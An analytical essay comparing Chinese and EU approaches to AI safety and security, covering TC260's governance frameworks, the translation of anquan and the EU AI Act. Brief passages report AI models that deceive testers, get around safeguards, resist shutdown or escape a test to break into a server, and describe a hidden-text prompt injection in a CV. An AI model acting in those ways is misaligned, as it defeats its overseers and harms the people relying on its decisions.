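TC260 used "safety" in the English title of its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) keeps that title for version 2.0, but *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025), a news item from the digital-policy project CADE, uses "security". The item contains a stray line reading "ChatGPT said:", so a chatbot may have chosen the word. A reader who saw the two English titles separately could easily think that China had issued two frameworks.

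The official English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) also varies. It mostly uses "safety risks", but one heading reads "Safety and security risks". Another passage says false or harmful AI output threatens the "safety of citizens' lives and property, national security, ideological security". The Chinese text uses *anquan* for all three, but "ideological safety" would sound very odd in English.

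TC260 may have chosen "safety" for the Framework's title with foreign readers in mind. The Framework is meant to build consensus among governments and international organisations, and by 2024 "AI safety" was the usual international term. The generative AI standard, by contrast, mainly addresses companies that serve the Chinese public. TC260 used "safety" again in May 2026 for its *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, according to *China promotes human-centered AI governance* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) in the state newspaper China Daily.

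The audience doesn't always explain the choice between "safety" and "security", though. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by a US research group that warns of extreme AI risks, quotes two Chinese statements about international cooperation. In one, China wants to address "international AI development, security, and governance". In the other, from July 2025, it wants "a widely recognized safety governance framework". The difference in wording is not good evidence of a change in policy.

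### Development, anquan and political security

Chinese leaders often pair *anquan* with development. The CCP Central Committee's *中國共產黨第二十屆中央委員會第三次全體會議公報* (2024), the communiqué of a Party meeting that July, praises the leadership for coordinating "development and *anquan*" (*fazhan he anquan*). A few lines later it turns to national security and social stability, so "security" is the natural English translation here. TC260 applied the pair to AI in the first principle of its Framework, as "equal emphasis on development and security".

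The pairing is sometimes a trade-off between growth and caution, but Chinese policy advisers also like to quote an old Party saying, which Sheehan gives as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." On that view, a country that slows its AI research too much loses *anquan* because it falls behind its rivals. The Trump administration similarly treats the AI race as a national security priority. The Chinese saying would hardly make sense in English if a translator used "safety" instead of "security."

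China's national security doctrine is another major reason the term is so broad. Xi introduced the "holistic national security concept" in 2014, and the National Security Law of 2015 made it a legal principle. The law makes the people's security the purpose of national security work and treats political security as fundamental, with economic, military, cultural and social security in supporting roles. Political security means above all keeping the Party in power and preserving the socialist system. A chatbot's answer about Chinese history can therefore be a matter of *anquan* even if no user is harmed and nobody has attacked the chatbot.

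The term was already this broad before ChatGPT. The CAICT paper translated by DigiChina lists unemployment caused by AI as a "societal security" risk, next to biased data, software flaws and threats to the political system. It also includes censorship and monitoring public opinion among AI's "security applications", so it treats AI as both a source of danger and a tool for protecting the state. Most readers would not expect "safety" or "security" to cover job losses, and they would certainly not expect "safety" to cover censorship tools.

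### The comparison with German and French

*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, by the US advocacy group Center for AI Policy, describes English as one of the few languages that distinguish safety from security, and contrasts it with Chinese. German also has one word for both, *Sicherheit*, so if having a single word were enough to cause serious misunderstanding, German should cause it too.

German, like Chinese, uses one word for safety and security, and the German text of the EU's AI Act has the same legal force as the English. In the German text, a "safety component" is a *Sicherheitsbauteil*, "cybersecurity" is *Cybersicherheit*, and "national security" is *nationale Sicherheit*. German readers can tell these apart because each compound appears in a different setting. The Act also defines a safety component by what it does and what happens if it fails, so a manufacturer doesn't have to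 work out its duties from the word *Sicherheit* alone.

French has two words, *sécurité* and *sûreté*, but which one means "safety" and which means "security" depends on the industry. In aviation, *sécurité* concerns accidents and *sûreté* concerns attacks, while the nuclear industry uses them the other way round. The French version of the AI Act uses *sécurité* for both meanings, in *composant de sécurité* (safety component), *cybersécurité* (cybersecurity) and *sécurité nationale* (national security). The French and German versions would therefore give little support to a legal argument based on the English version's choice of "safety" over "security".

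The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is harder to translate because one of its chapters is titled "Safety and Security". German uses *Sicherheit* for both words, so a translator has to add an explanation or keep the English words, as German engineers often do. This problem only affects the title, and readers can still learn what a company has to do from the chapter's commitments.

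### Where the misunderstanding comes from

The single word is hard to interpret in short texts that don't define it. In the official English version of the Party decision of July 2024, the leadership promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates this more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", and infers what *anquan* means from the sentence's position. It comes in a part of the decision about public security, after food and drug safety and biosafety, and directly after cybersecurity. The leadership dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan therefore concludes that the sentence refers to large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics.

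That conclusion mostly settles what the word means, but it leaves the policy unclear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while the *People's Daily* article stressed the dangers of large models. Chinese readers faced the same uncertainty. Using one English word for *anquan* in such a text makes it look more precise than it is, which is a good reason to use Sheehan's clumsy "safety/security". *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies whose work is similar to that of the American and British AI safety institutes, does the same when translating the titles of its Chinese sources. It treats the two meanings of *anquan* as a separate problem from the differences between Chinese and Western definitions of AI safety.

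A dispute over a company pledge shows why the meanings of *anquan* need to be separated. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, signed a set of commitments on AI *anquan*. Experts disagreed about what the pledge showed, even though the English version uses both words, "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw it as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers agreed on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project warned against that reading because ten of the signatories had also contributed to the generative AI standard, which includes rules on political content.

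Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu AI's models listed none and generated praise for the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's model listed some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. These responses are good evidence that political control shapes what "safe" output means in practice, but weaker evidence against Singer's view, since a company can censor its chatbot and also worry about catastrophic risks.

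The generative AI rules once covered both safety and security. In February 2024, TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in making malware and weapons. Three months later, the first draft of the national standard still had *anquan* in its title, but it left out the language on long-term risks, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*.

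## China's AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the broadest official Chinese list of the harms that AI might cause. The committee has published a version in Chinese and English every September since 2024. All three versions sort the risks into classes, set out technical countermeasures for each class, and then advise governments, companies and users.

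TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. According to the state news agency Xinhua's notice of the release, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the CAC guided the work and its data and technology centre took part. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, counts 26 research institutes, universities and companies among the drafters, so some of the firms that the CAC regulates helped to describe the risks.

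### Legal force and influence

The Framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that version 3.0 is guidance, not law, but that regulators can use it as a standard when they supervise companies. A company that ignores the guidance may find it harder to persuade an official that it took reasonable care.

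The Framework may also indicate what future binding rules will contain. Sheehan and Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), expected version 2.0 to preview technical standards and possibly regulations, because the CAC and TC260 also make many of China's AI rules and standards. TC260 released version 2.0 together with the national computer emergency team.

Later events loosely fit that expectation. Version 2.0 covered ethical risks, and in May 2026 TC260 issued its Ethics-Safety Guidelines (TC260-005) on the same subject, though these are guidelines too. Existing documents also influence the framework. When TC260 wrote version 3.0, China already had a document on how to identify AI agents, GB/Z 185-2026, and OhmyNews describes the new advice on agents as built on it.

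Chinese statutes cover AI risk in much less detail. An article added to the Cybersecurity Law from 1 January 2026 commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and *anquan* oversight, but it doesn't list any risks. The Framework ranks below statute but is more useful to officials who want to know what to monitor.

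### Two classes of risk in version 1.0

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, circulated the first version in English as *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). TC260 divided the risks into inherent risks, which come from the technology itself (models and algorithms, data, and the systems they run on), and application risks, which come from its use. Application risks fall into four domains, which the consultancy Asia Growth Partners lists on its page *AI Safety Governance Framework* as network, real-world, cognitive and ethical.

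Five entries show how much the list holds.

| Risk in version 1.0 | Class | What is at stake | Source of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Inherent (models and algorithms) | Correct decisions by the system | Changing conditions or deliberate interference |
| Loss of chips, software and tools | Inherent (systems) | The AI industry's supplies | Other governments |
| Output that threatens ideological security | Application (network) | The political order | Whoever produces or spreads the content |
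| Help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | Application (real world) | Lives and national security | People who misuse a model |
| Changed attitudes to work, education and having children | Application (ethics) | The social order | Ordinary use |

An engineer could test a model for the first and fourth entries, robustness and weapons. The engineer might show a driving system a stop sign in fog, then one with a misleading sticker on it, or measure how much a model helps a novice build a weapon. But no test of a model can predict whether a foreign government will cut off chip sales, and deciding whether a text threatens ideological security requires political judgement.

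TC260 sorts risks by where in a system's life they start, so its two classes do not match the engineers' distinction between safety and security. Robustness covers both the fog, which is an accident, and the sticker, which is an attack. Poisoned training data is also an inherent risk, even though an attacker causes it. Sorting risks this way helps in deciding who should fix a problem. A developer can work on robustness, while a hospital or a bank has to watch how its staff use the product.

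Sorting harms by origin also makes it easier to put very different harms on one list. TC260 only had to decide whether a harm started in the technology or in its use. In 2023, NIST had treated "safe", "secure" and "fair" as separate properties, and it had no property for the political order.

### Derivative risks and grades in version 2.0

In September 2025 TC260 added a third class, *yansheng* risks, which it translates as both "derivative" and "secondary". China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), an edited English version of Wen's interview, gives employment and ethics as the main examples. The new class partly regrouped material from version 1.0, which already had an ethical domain and a remark on changing attitudes to employment, but version 2.0 made jobs an explicit concern.

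The new class still differs in substance from application risks. An application risk usually involves a particular use that goes wrong, such as a fraud or a mistaken diagnosis, whereas a derivative risk can come from the combined effect of thousands of successful uses. For example, translation software could work so well that most translators lose their jobs, even though no product failed or was misused. The tasks of the American CAISI cover almost no risks of this kind.

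SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that version 2.0 also introduced principles for grading risks. The grades are meant to help companies decide which risks to spend money on. In version 3.0, the grade depends on factors that include the setting in which people use a system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The same language model would presumably get a low grade as a writing aid in one office and a much higher one if it advised doctors across a province. These three factors indicate how much damage a failure could do, but they do not directly measure how likely a failure is.

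OhmyNews reports that the scale in version 3.0 has five grades and leaves room for more detailed rules in each industry. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from the state broadcaster's CCTV News, presents the matching of measures to grades as one of the main differences from earlier versions.

TC260 made two other additions in 2025 that were meant for foreign as well as Chinese readers. It appended a set of principles for trustworthy AI, and it added preventing loss of control to the Framework's governing principles. Version 1.0 had treated loss of control as a future possibility. In its announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC said it hoped version 2.0 would help cooperation under multilateral mechanisms.

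### Agents and robots in version 3.0

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) attributes the latest revision to AI's shift from answering questions to carrying out tasks. When a chatbot misunderstands a request, it gives a bad answer, but an agent may delete files or send money before anyone sees the error.

TC260 therefore gave agents their own heading among the application risks, with four entries that roughly follow the way an agent works:

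- **Identity and permissions.** Someone steals an agent's credentials, or its owner gives it more access than the task needs.
- **Reasoning and planning.** The agent misreads what the user wants, or an attacker diverts it to another goal.
- **Use of tools.** A plug-in or an outside service that the agent relies on returns corrupted data.
- **Memory.** False or sensitive information stays in the agent's memory and affects later decisions.

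A second new heading covers embodied AI, meaning AI in robots, vehicles and other machines. Its entries include sensors that can be confused by a sudden change of light, and surgical and factory robots that injure people. They also include the risks that humanlike machines used for care and companionship may make users emotionally dependent, and that one unit's failure can spread through a group of machines, such as warehouse robots or drones.

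Wen sees this as a structural shift. Earlier internet regulation dealt with things people had carried from the physical world into the virtual one, whereas an agent's online actions can now have effects offline. The point is sound for agents but less so for robots, because factories had dangerous robots and rules for them long before language models.

The new headings also make the classes overlap. TC260 lists models that break rules, get around safeguards or deceive their testers to finish a task as an inherent risk. It lists agents that launch cyber attacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate goal as an application risk. A model that escapes a test and breaks into someone's server fits both entries, and TC260 reports that models have already done this.

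Appendix 2, on managing the risks of agents, is nine pages long in Chinese, while the other two appendices total five. According to OhmyNews, it recommends giving each agent a unique identity and the fewest permissions it needs, asking a human to approve high-risk operations, and cancelling the agent's credentials when it goes out of service. The site compares this to managing staff from hiring to departure, which fits because much of the advice is about what the organisation using the agent should do, whatever model the agent runs on.

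TC260 is also more specific than before about the people who release models. It criticises closed models because their makers design the safety mechanisms alone and outsiders can hardly check them. Its concern with open models is that users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy once a flaw is found. TC260 does not use these criticisms to recommend one kind of release over the other.

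### Export controls as an inherent risk

In clause 2.1.4(c) of version 3.0, TC260 accuses "individual countries" of holding back development through technological monopolies, export controls and other unilateral coercive measures, and of maliciously blocking the global AI supply chain. It warns that this could lead to a loss of chips, software, tools and services. TC260 does not name the United States, but US restrictions on advanced chips are the obvious target.

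This clause, which OhmyNews calls the most notable in the document, is nearly identical to one that version 1.0 also listed among the inherent risks. The main addition in 2026 is the word "services", which might cover cloud computing or access to foreign models.

The clause does not fit well under inherent risks, which TC260 describes at the start of the same chapter as technical defects or weaknesses in models, algorithms, data, computing facilities and their environment. An export ban is a government decision, and it does not make a chip defective. The best argument for the classification is that a hospital system becomes less reliable when it can no longer get spare parts or software repairs, and a careful engineer would plan for the loss of a supplier. But that argument would apply equally if the cause were a bankruptcy or an earthquake, and the clause mentions only hostile states.

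Lutnick did something similar in Washington when he gave CAISI the task of guarding American technology against foreign regulation. In each case, a document about AI safety or security treats a rival government's policy as part of the problem. Lutnick made countering that policy one of an agency's tasks, while TC260 listed the policy as a technical risk, alongside faulty chips and insecure software components.

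The principles for trustworthy AI in Appendix 3 are also partly diplomatic. OhmyNews reports that they include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. Only a state or a company can be forced to take sides, so this second principle concerns relations between countries more than properties of a system such as accuracy or explainability.

A paper that China submitted to a UN body in July 2026 probably shows what the principle means. According to Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026), the paper states that countries have the right to choose their own AI technologies, products and services, and that none should have to take sides. That would matter most to countries under pressure to choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

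### The State Security Minister's six risks

Other Chinese officials sort the dangers differently. In the same month as version 3.0, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, whose ministry runs China's main civilian intelligence service, set out six risks in a magazine article on cyberspace affairs. The Hong Kong news site HK01 lists them and quotes the article at length in *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau head at the CAC, had named five challenges at a press conference on 1 September, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*.

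| Place | Chen Yixin, Ministry of State Security | Wang Lihong, CAC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threats to political security | Flaws in the technology, such as opaque algorithms and bias |
| 2 | A new stage in cyber attack and defence | Frontier models that find software weaknesses and escape control |
| 3 | Theft and leaks of secrets | AI agents with wide access |
| 4 | Foreign monopolies and technology restrictions | Misuse, with illegal content and falling demand for labour |
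| 5 | Laws and ethical rules that lag behind | "Technological hegemony", including export controls |
| 6 | Changes in warfare | |

Chen's first risk is that hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated commentators to spread political rumours and stir up antagonism. He calls this a direct threat to political, institutional and ideological security. A perfectly reliable model would increase this danger because it would produce better fakes. Wang's first risk, by contrast, comes from unreliable systems and exists even when nobody intends harm.

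Their third risks differ in much the same way. Chen worries about Chinese users sending sensitive data abroad by entering it into foreign AI products. Wang worries about what an agent can do on the computer where it runs, and about attackers taking over the agent. Both officials would call these risks *anquan*, but to address them Chen would keep people away from certain products, while Wang would limit an agent's permissions.

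The two lists share some central concerns. Both officials put cyber attacks second, and Chen cites the American models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of the new stage. Both also complain of foreign restrictions, which Chen says certain countries impose in the name of national security. Lutnick made a similar complaint about regulation in the US. Wang adds that some countries publish misleading test reports to discredit foreign models. Global Times does not identify the reports, but CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are likely candidates.

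The different order is not very surprising, because an intelligence service looks for enemies and a technical regulator looks for faults in the products it regulates. It does not show that the two bodies disagree about policy, but it does mean that a foreign negotiator who hears "AI *anquan*" from a Chinese official needs to know which ministry the official comes from.

The Foreign Ministry had a different emphasis again. When asked on 15 September about warnings from American researchers, its spokesperson Guo Jiakun stressed safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and mentioned the Framework's release the day before, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026). He also promised to take "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, using the Framework's own terms. Guo was answering foreign journalists, and he emphasized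 the risk they had asked about, which is one of many the Framework lists.

### Two readings of the Framework

Sheehan and Singer treat the Framework as evidence of how China's AI policy community thinks. They saw growing concern in version 2.0 about the misuse of open-source models and about loss of control, and they considered it worth attention abroad because Chinese standards affect products used worldwide. Their claim requires only that the drafters meant what they wrote about these risks. That is easier to believe since version 3.0, which describes models that resist shutdown and break out of tests.

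The China Media Project's criticism is that *anquan* includes political control. Colville based his warning about the company pledge on the signatories' part in the content rules and on their chatbots' answers. The Framework provides more direct evidence, because TC260 included ideological security in the list from the first version.

The two readings are compatible as descriptions but differ on how much weight the political entries carry. The text alone can't settle this because it is a list without budgets or penalties, so enforcement is a better guide. A provider has to meet content standards before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, whereas much of the advice on agents is still non-binding. This supports Colville's reading for now. If the CAC made the agent appendix a condition for launching a product, Sheehan and Singer's reading would be much stronger.

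### The three questions put to version 3.0

The first principle of version 3.0 is its fullest statement of what it protects. In it, TC260 asks for prompt action on risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and the survival and development of humanity. This range is wider than in the American texts of 2026, which no longer include individual rights. The supply-chain clause adds the AI industry to what is protected. TC260 also calls innovation and development the "first priority" and recommends regulatory sandboxes, or supervised trials, to give new products room for mistakes. OhmyNews reports that the sandboxes have entry criteria for each sector and conditions under which participants are not held liable.

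TC260 covers nearly all sources of harm. Inherent risks include faults in the technology and attacks on it. For application risks, the Chinese text uses three verbs that differ in the user's intent: *wuyong* (using something wrongly by mistake), *lanyong* (abusing it) and *eyong* (using it for evil ends). Derivative risks cover unintended side effects, and the export-control clause adds foreign governments as a source. Because the definition includes both accident and malice, an incident rarely falls outside *anquan* because of its cause, whereas the fraudster's letter was excluded for that reason under Lin and colleagues' definitions.

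The Framework is less definite about who decides whether protection is enough. Companies carry the main responsibility. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies that drafted version 3.0, described to CCTV News a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. The first two steps resemble those in the White House Accord, which does not include checks by a regulator.

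It is unclear how much of this system works yet. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, admitted that China still lacks regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safeguards. Without such testing, a regulator who checks a company's self-assessment on these points will have little to compare it with.

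## The European Union: safety as product safety and fundamental rights

EU legislators regulate AI with methods they first developed for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) binds companies, unlike the frameworks from NIST and TC260. Legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the Act with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most initiatives elsewhere.

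### How EU product law works

Many EU product laws set essential requirements, which state what result a product must achieve but not how. A law on lifts might require that closing doors do not crush passengers. At the Commission's request, European standards bodies then write harmonised standards with the technical detail, such as the greatest force a door may exert. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to that standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers may prove compliance in some other way, but they then do not benefit from this presumption.

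Before selling the product, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment to show that the product meets the requirements. For riskier products, a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state, must take part. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the letters CE on the product and can sell it in all 27 member states. The CE marking is the manufacturer's own statement, so it can appear on a product that no official has examined. National market surveillance authorities check products later and can have dangerous ones withdrawn.

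### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act uses all of these tools but applies them to harms that the rules for lifts and toys hardly deal with. Article 1 provides for "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights enshrined in the Charter", the EU's bill of rights, and also mentions democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. This wording is from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's edition of the current text.

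Article 1 lists safety alongside fundamental rights and does not rank it above them. The Act defines 70 terms, including "deep fake" and "floating-point operation", but not "safety" or "security".

Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". A rare but severe harm can therefore pose as much risk as a common but mild one, although the Act has no formula for comparing them. The definition does not limit harm to physical injury or specify who or what causes it, so an unfair rejection by a bank can count as harm.

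"Safety" has a narrower meaning in the term "safety component". Under Article 3(14), a component qualifies if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. This is the older product-safety sense, which does not include fundamental rights. In a lift, AI software that detects a hand between closing doors is a safety component because of its purpose. Software that shortens waiting times is a safety component only if a fault in it could hurt somebody, for instance by moving the lift while the doors are open.

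This wording dates from July 2026, when the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. The legislators thought the old definition might cover AI that poses little danger, so they excluded software used only for purposes such as convenience or better performance. According to the European Parliament's summary, the definition now covers only systems likely to harm people's health and safety or property. Providers decide what their systems are for, but they can't avoid the rules by calling a dangerous function a convenience, because the failure test applies whatever the intended purpose.

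Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. There are two routes into this category.

| | Product route, Article 6(1) | Listed uses, Article 6(2) |
|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | A safety component or product under a law listed in Annex I, if the product needs a third-party assessment | A use listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing |
| Example | Software that detects a hand between lift doors | Software that ranks job applications |
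| Main harm in the example | Injury | Discrimination |
| Assessment before sale | Under the product's own rules, often with a notified body | By the provider alone, except for some biometric systems |

### A hiring system under the Act

Suppose a supermarket chain uses a software company's system to rank job applications. The system learned from records of past hires, most of whom were men, and it gives women lower scores. It puts nobody in physical danger, so it could be "safe" in NIST's sense, and none of CAISI's six tasks covers it. Under the AI Act it is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment.

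Listed systems are exempt from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format could qualify. But a listed system that profiles people, for example by scoring job applicants, is always high-risk.

The software company is the "provider" and has most of the duties. Under Article 9, it must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Article 10 requires it to examine the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. Here, it should notice how few women are in the records.

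Checking for ethnic bias is harder, because the company may need to know applicants' ethnic origin, which data protection law normally stops it from processing. Article 4a makes an exception if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The company must delete the information once it has corrected the bias.

The company must also design the system so that staff can understand its output, override it and stop it. The system's instructions must state, when appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. The company then carries out the conformity assessment without a notified body, registers the system in an EU database and adds the CE marking. If the company later has reason to think the system breaks the rules, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system.

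The supermarket chain is the "deployer". It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the ranking and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. If the chain has reason to think that the system endangers applicants' rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and alert the provider and the authorities.

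The makers of the lift software and the hiring software have similar duties, but a notified body will often check the lift, while the maker of the hiring software assesses its own product. Article 1 ranks rights equally with safety, but in this example rights get less independent checking before sale. The difference comes from the assessment route, not from a rule that rights matter less. Safety software for the water supply is also on the Annex III list, and its provider also assesses it without a notified body.

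### The dispute over rights as a product property

One objection to this design is that respect for fundamental rights is not a property of a product. An engineer can measure the force of a lift door in a laboratory and expect the same result from other doors of that model. Whether a hiring system discriminates, however, depends on the job, the applicants and how the employer uses the ranking, none of which the software company controls.

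Two tests for bias can give different results for the same system. Suppose a hiring system invites exactly those applicants who have a forklift licence, and 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women have one. The system makes no mistakes about who has a licence, so comparing error rates shows no bias, but comparing invitation rates shows a large gap, 50% against 30%. A technical standard can't settle which test matters, because under EU discrimination law much depends on whether the job really requires the licence. A court can decide that for one employer, but a software company can't do so in advance for all its customers.

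Parts of the Act support the objection. Under Article 9, the risk that remains after all precautions must be "judged to be acceptable". In the hiring case, the software company makes that judgement, but the applicants suffer the harm. Article 9 also limits the company's risk management to what it can reasonably achieve through design, development or technical information. The legislators foresaw that harmonised standards might "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns", and allowed the Commission to write its own specifications if no adequate standard is expected.

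The fundamental-rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act covers how an organisation will use an AI system. Before first use, certain deployers must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect and what specific harms it could cause. They must also describe the human oversight and their plans for handling complaints and any harm that occurs. They send the results to the market surveillance authority but do not need its approval.

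This partly answers the objection, because an employer knows the job and the applicants far better than a software company does. But the duty covers only public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems, so a city council that used the hiring system would have to carry out an assessment, but the supermarket chain would not.

Another reply is that standards can set out how to sample test data, which groups to compare and what to record, even though they cannot settle what counts as discrimination. The records could later help a court or an equality body, and Article 77 now lets national rights bodies obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority. However, the standards are late, and the European Union gave their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

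The objection shows convincingly that a CE marking on hiring software doesn't prove the software respects applicants' rights. It is a weaker argument against testing, because physical safety also involves value judgements, such as how much risk of injury is acceptable, and a provider that never compares results for men and women could miss even crude discrimination.

### Where the Act deals with security

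Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It distinguishes robustness from cybersecurity much as an engineer would. Robustness means withstanding errors and faults in the system's operation or surroundings, while cybersecurity means resisting "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its vulnerabilities. These attackers might poison the training data or give the system inputs designed to cause mistakes, such as a CV with hidden white text that tells the model to rank it first.

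In other parts of the Act, "safety" covers deliberate misuse. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can apply to a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures". The legislators' examples include training a model to refuse and filtering its output. Engineers who reserve "safety" for accidents would not use the word for these measures, because people usually make such images on purpose.

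National security is mostly outside the Act. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems to the extent that they serve "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who uses them. It also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged. The EU treaties reserve national security to the member states, so the exclusion mainly reflects the limits of EU law. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If the police later used an army's image-recognition system to look for suspects, the Act would apply to that use.

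The Act therefore does not cover much of what Washington and Beijing call security. It does not assign any authority a task like CAISI's, which is to compare domestic systems with those of adversaries. Article 17 comes closest to TC260's clause on export controls by requiring a provider's quality management to include "security-of-supply related measures", but it does not mention foreign governments. Dangers from the most capable general-purpose models, including help with weapons, fall mainly under separate rules on systemic risk.

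The Act also has no equivalent of China's political security. It protects democracy, and it treats the state as a possible source of harm. Article 5 bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places except for purposes such as finding missing persons or preventing a terrorist attack. Each of these uses needs authorisation from a court or an independent authority, although in urgent cases the police can start without it and request it within 24 hours.

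### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for the product route. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for the product route.

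DLA Piper, a law firm, warns companies not to treat this as a single extension. A bank that uses AI in decisions about staff may have to meet the earlier date, while a manufacturer must first work out whether its AI is a safety component. Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, including factory robots. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

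For systems already on the market, the duties apply only if the design changes significantly after the relevant date. Once one copy has been lawfully sold, later copies of the same type and model are exempt on the same terms. If the software company sold its first ranking system in November 2027, it could go on selling the unchanged version to private employers for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Discrimination and data protection law still applies to every employer.

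### The three questions put to the AI Act

The Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, along with property, democracy and the environment. It also aims to keep the internal market working and to widen the use of AI, but it does not aim to get ahead of the United States or China.

The EU AI Act covers almost every source of harm, including faults, biased data, foreseeable misuse, attacks and the authorities that use a system. Its main gaps concern the type of use. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and it imposes few duties on harmful uses that are neither on its list of prohibited practices nor on its list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the existing areas.

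Legislators decide which uses are high-risk, but the provider first judges whether a particular system is safe enough. A notified body checks that judgement for many products and some biometric systems. After the sale, a national authority can demand documents, have a system withdrawn and impose fines. The Commission's AI Office generally has this role instead if the same corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The White House Accord also leaves the first judgement to companies, but it gives no public authority the power to overrule them. European authorities will have that power over new hiring software from December 2027, under the high-risk rules.

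## The European Union: systemic risk from general-purpose models

The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on what a system is for. That works for hiring software, but a general-purpose AI model can rank applicants for one company and write code for another. EU legislators therefore wrote separate rules for providers of these models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The term comes from finance, where it describes the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others.

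### The definition in Article 3(65)

Article 3(65), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets three conditions for systemic risk, one of which is that the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises with each new generation. A model that led the field in 2024 may fall below that standard today, even though it can help someone plan a poisoning as much as before. The word "specific" narrows the definition further, because many harms, such as spam, don't require an advanced model.

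The risk must also have a "significant impact on the Union market", because of the models' reach or their negative effects. Legislators mention the market because much of the EU's power to regulate AI comes from its authority over trade between member states. The condition probably excludes few serious dangers, since an epidemic or a week without card payments would disrupt trade as well as hurt people.

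The negative effects may be on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole", which lists safety and public security separately. The effects need only be "reasonably foreseeable", which seems an easier test to meet than Lutnick's "demonstrable risks". Accidents and attacks both count, because intent doesn't matter.

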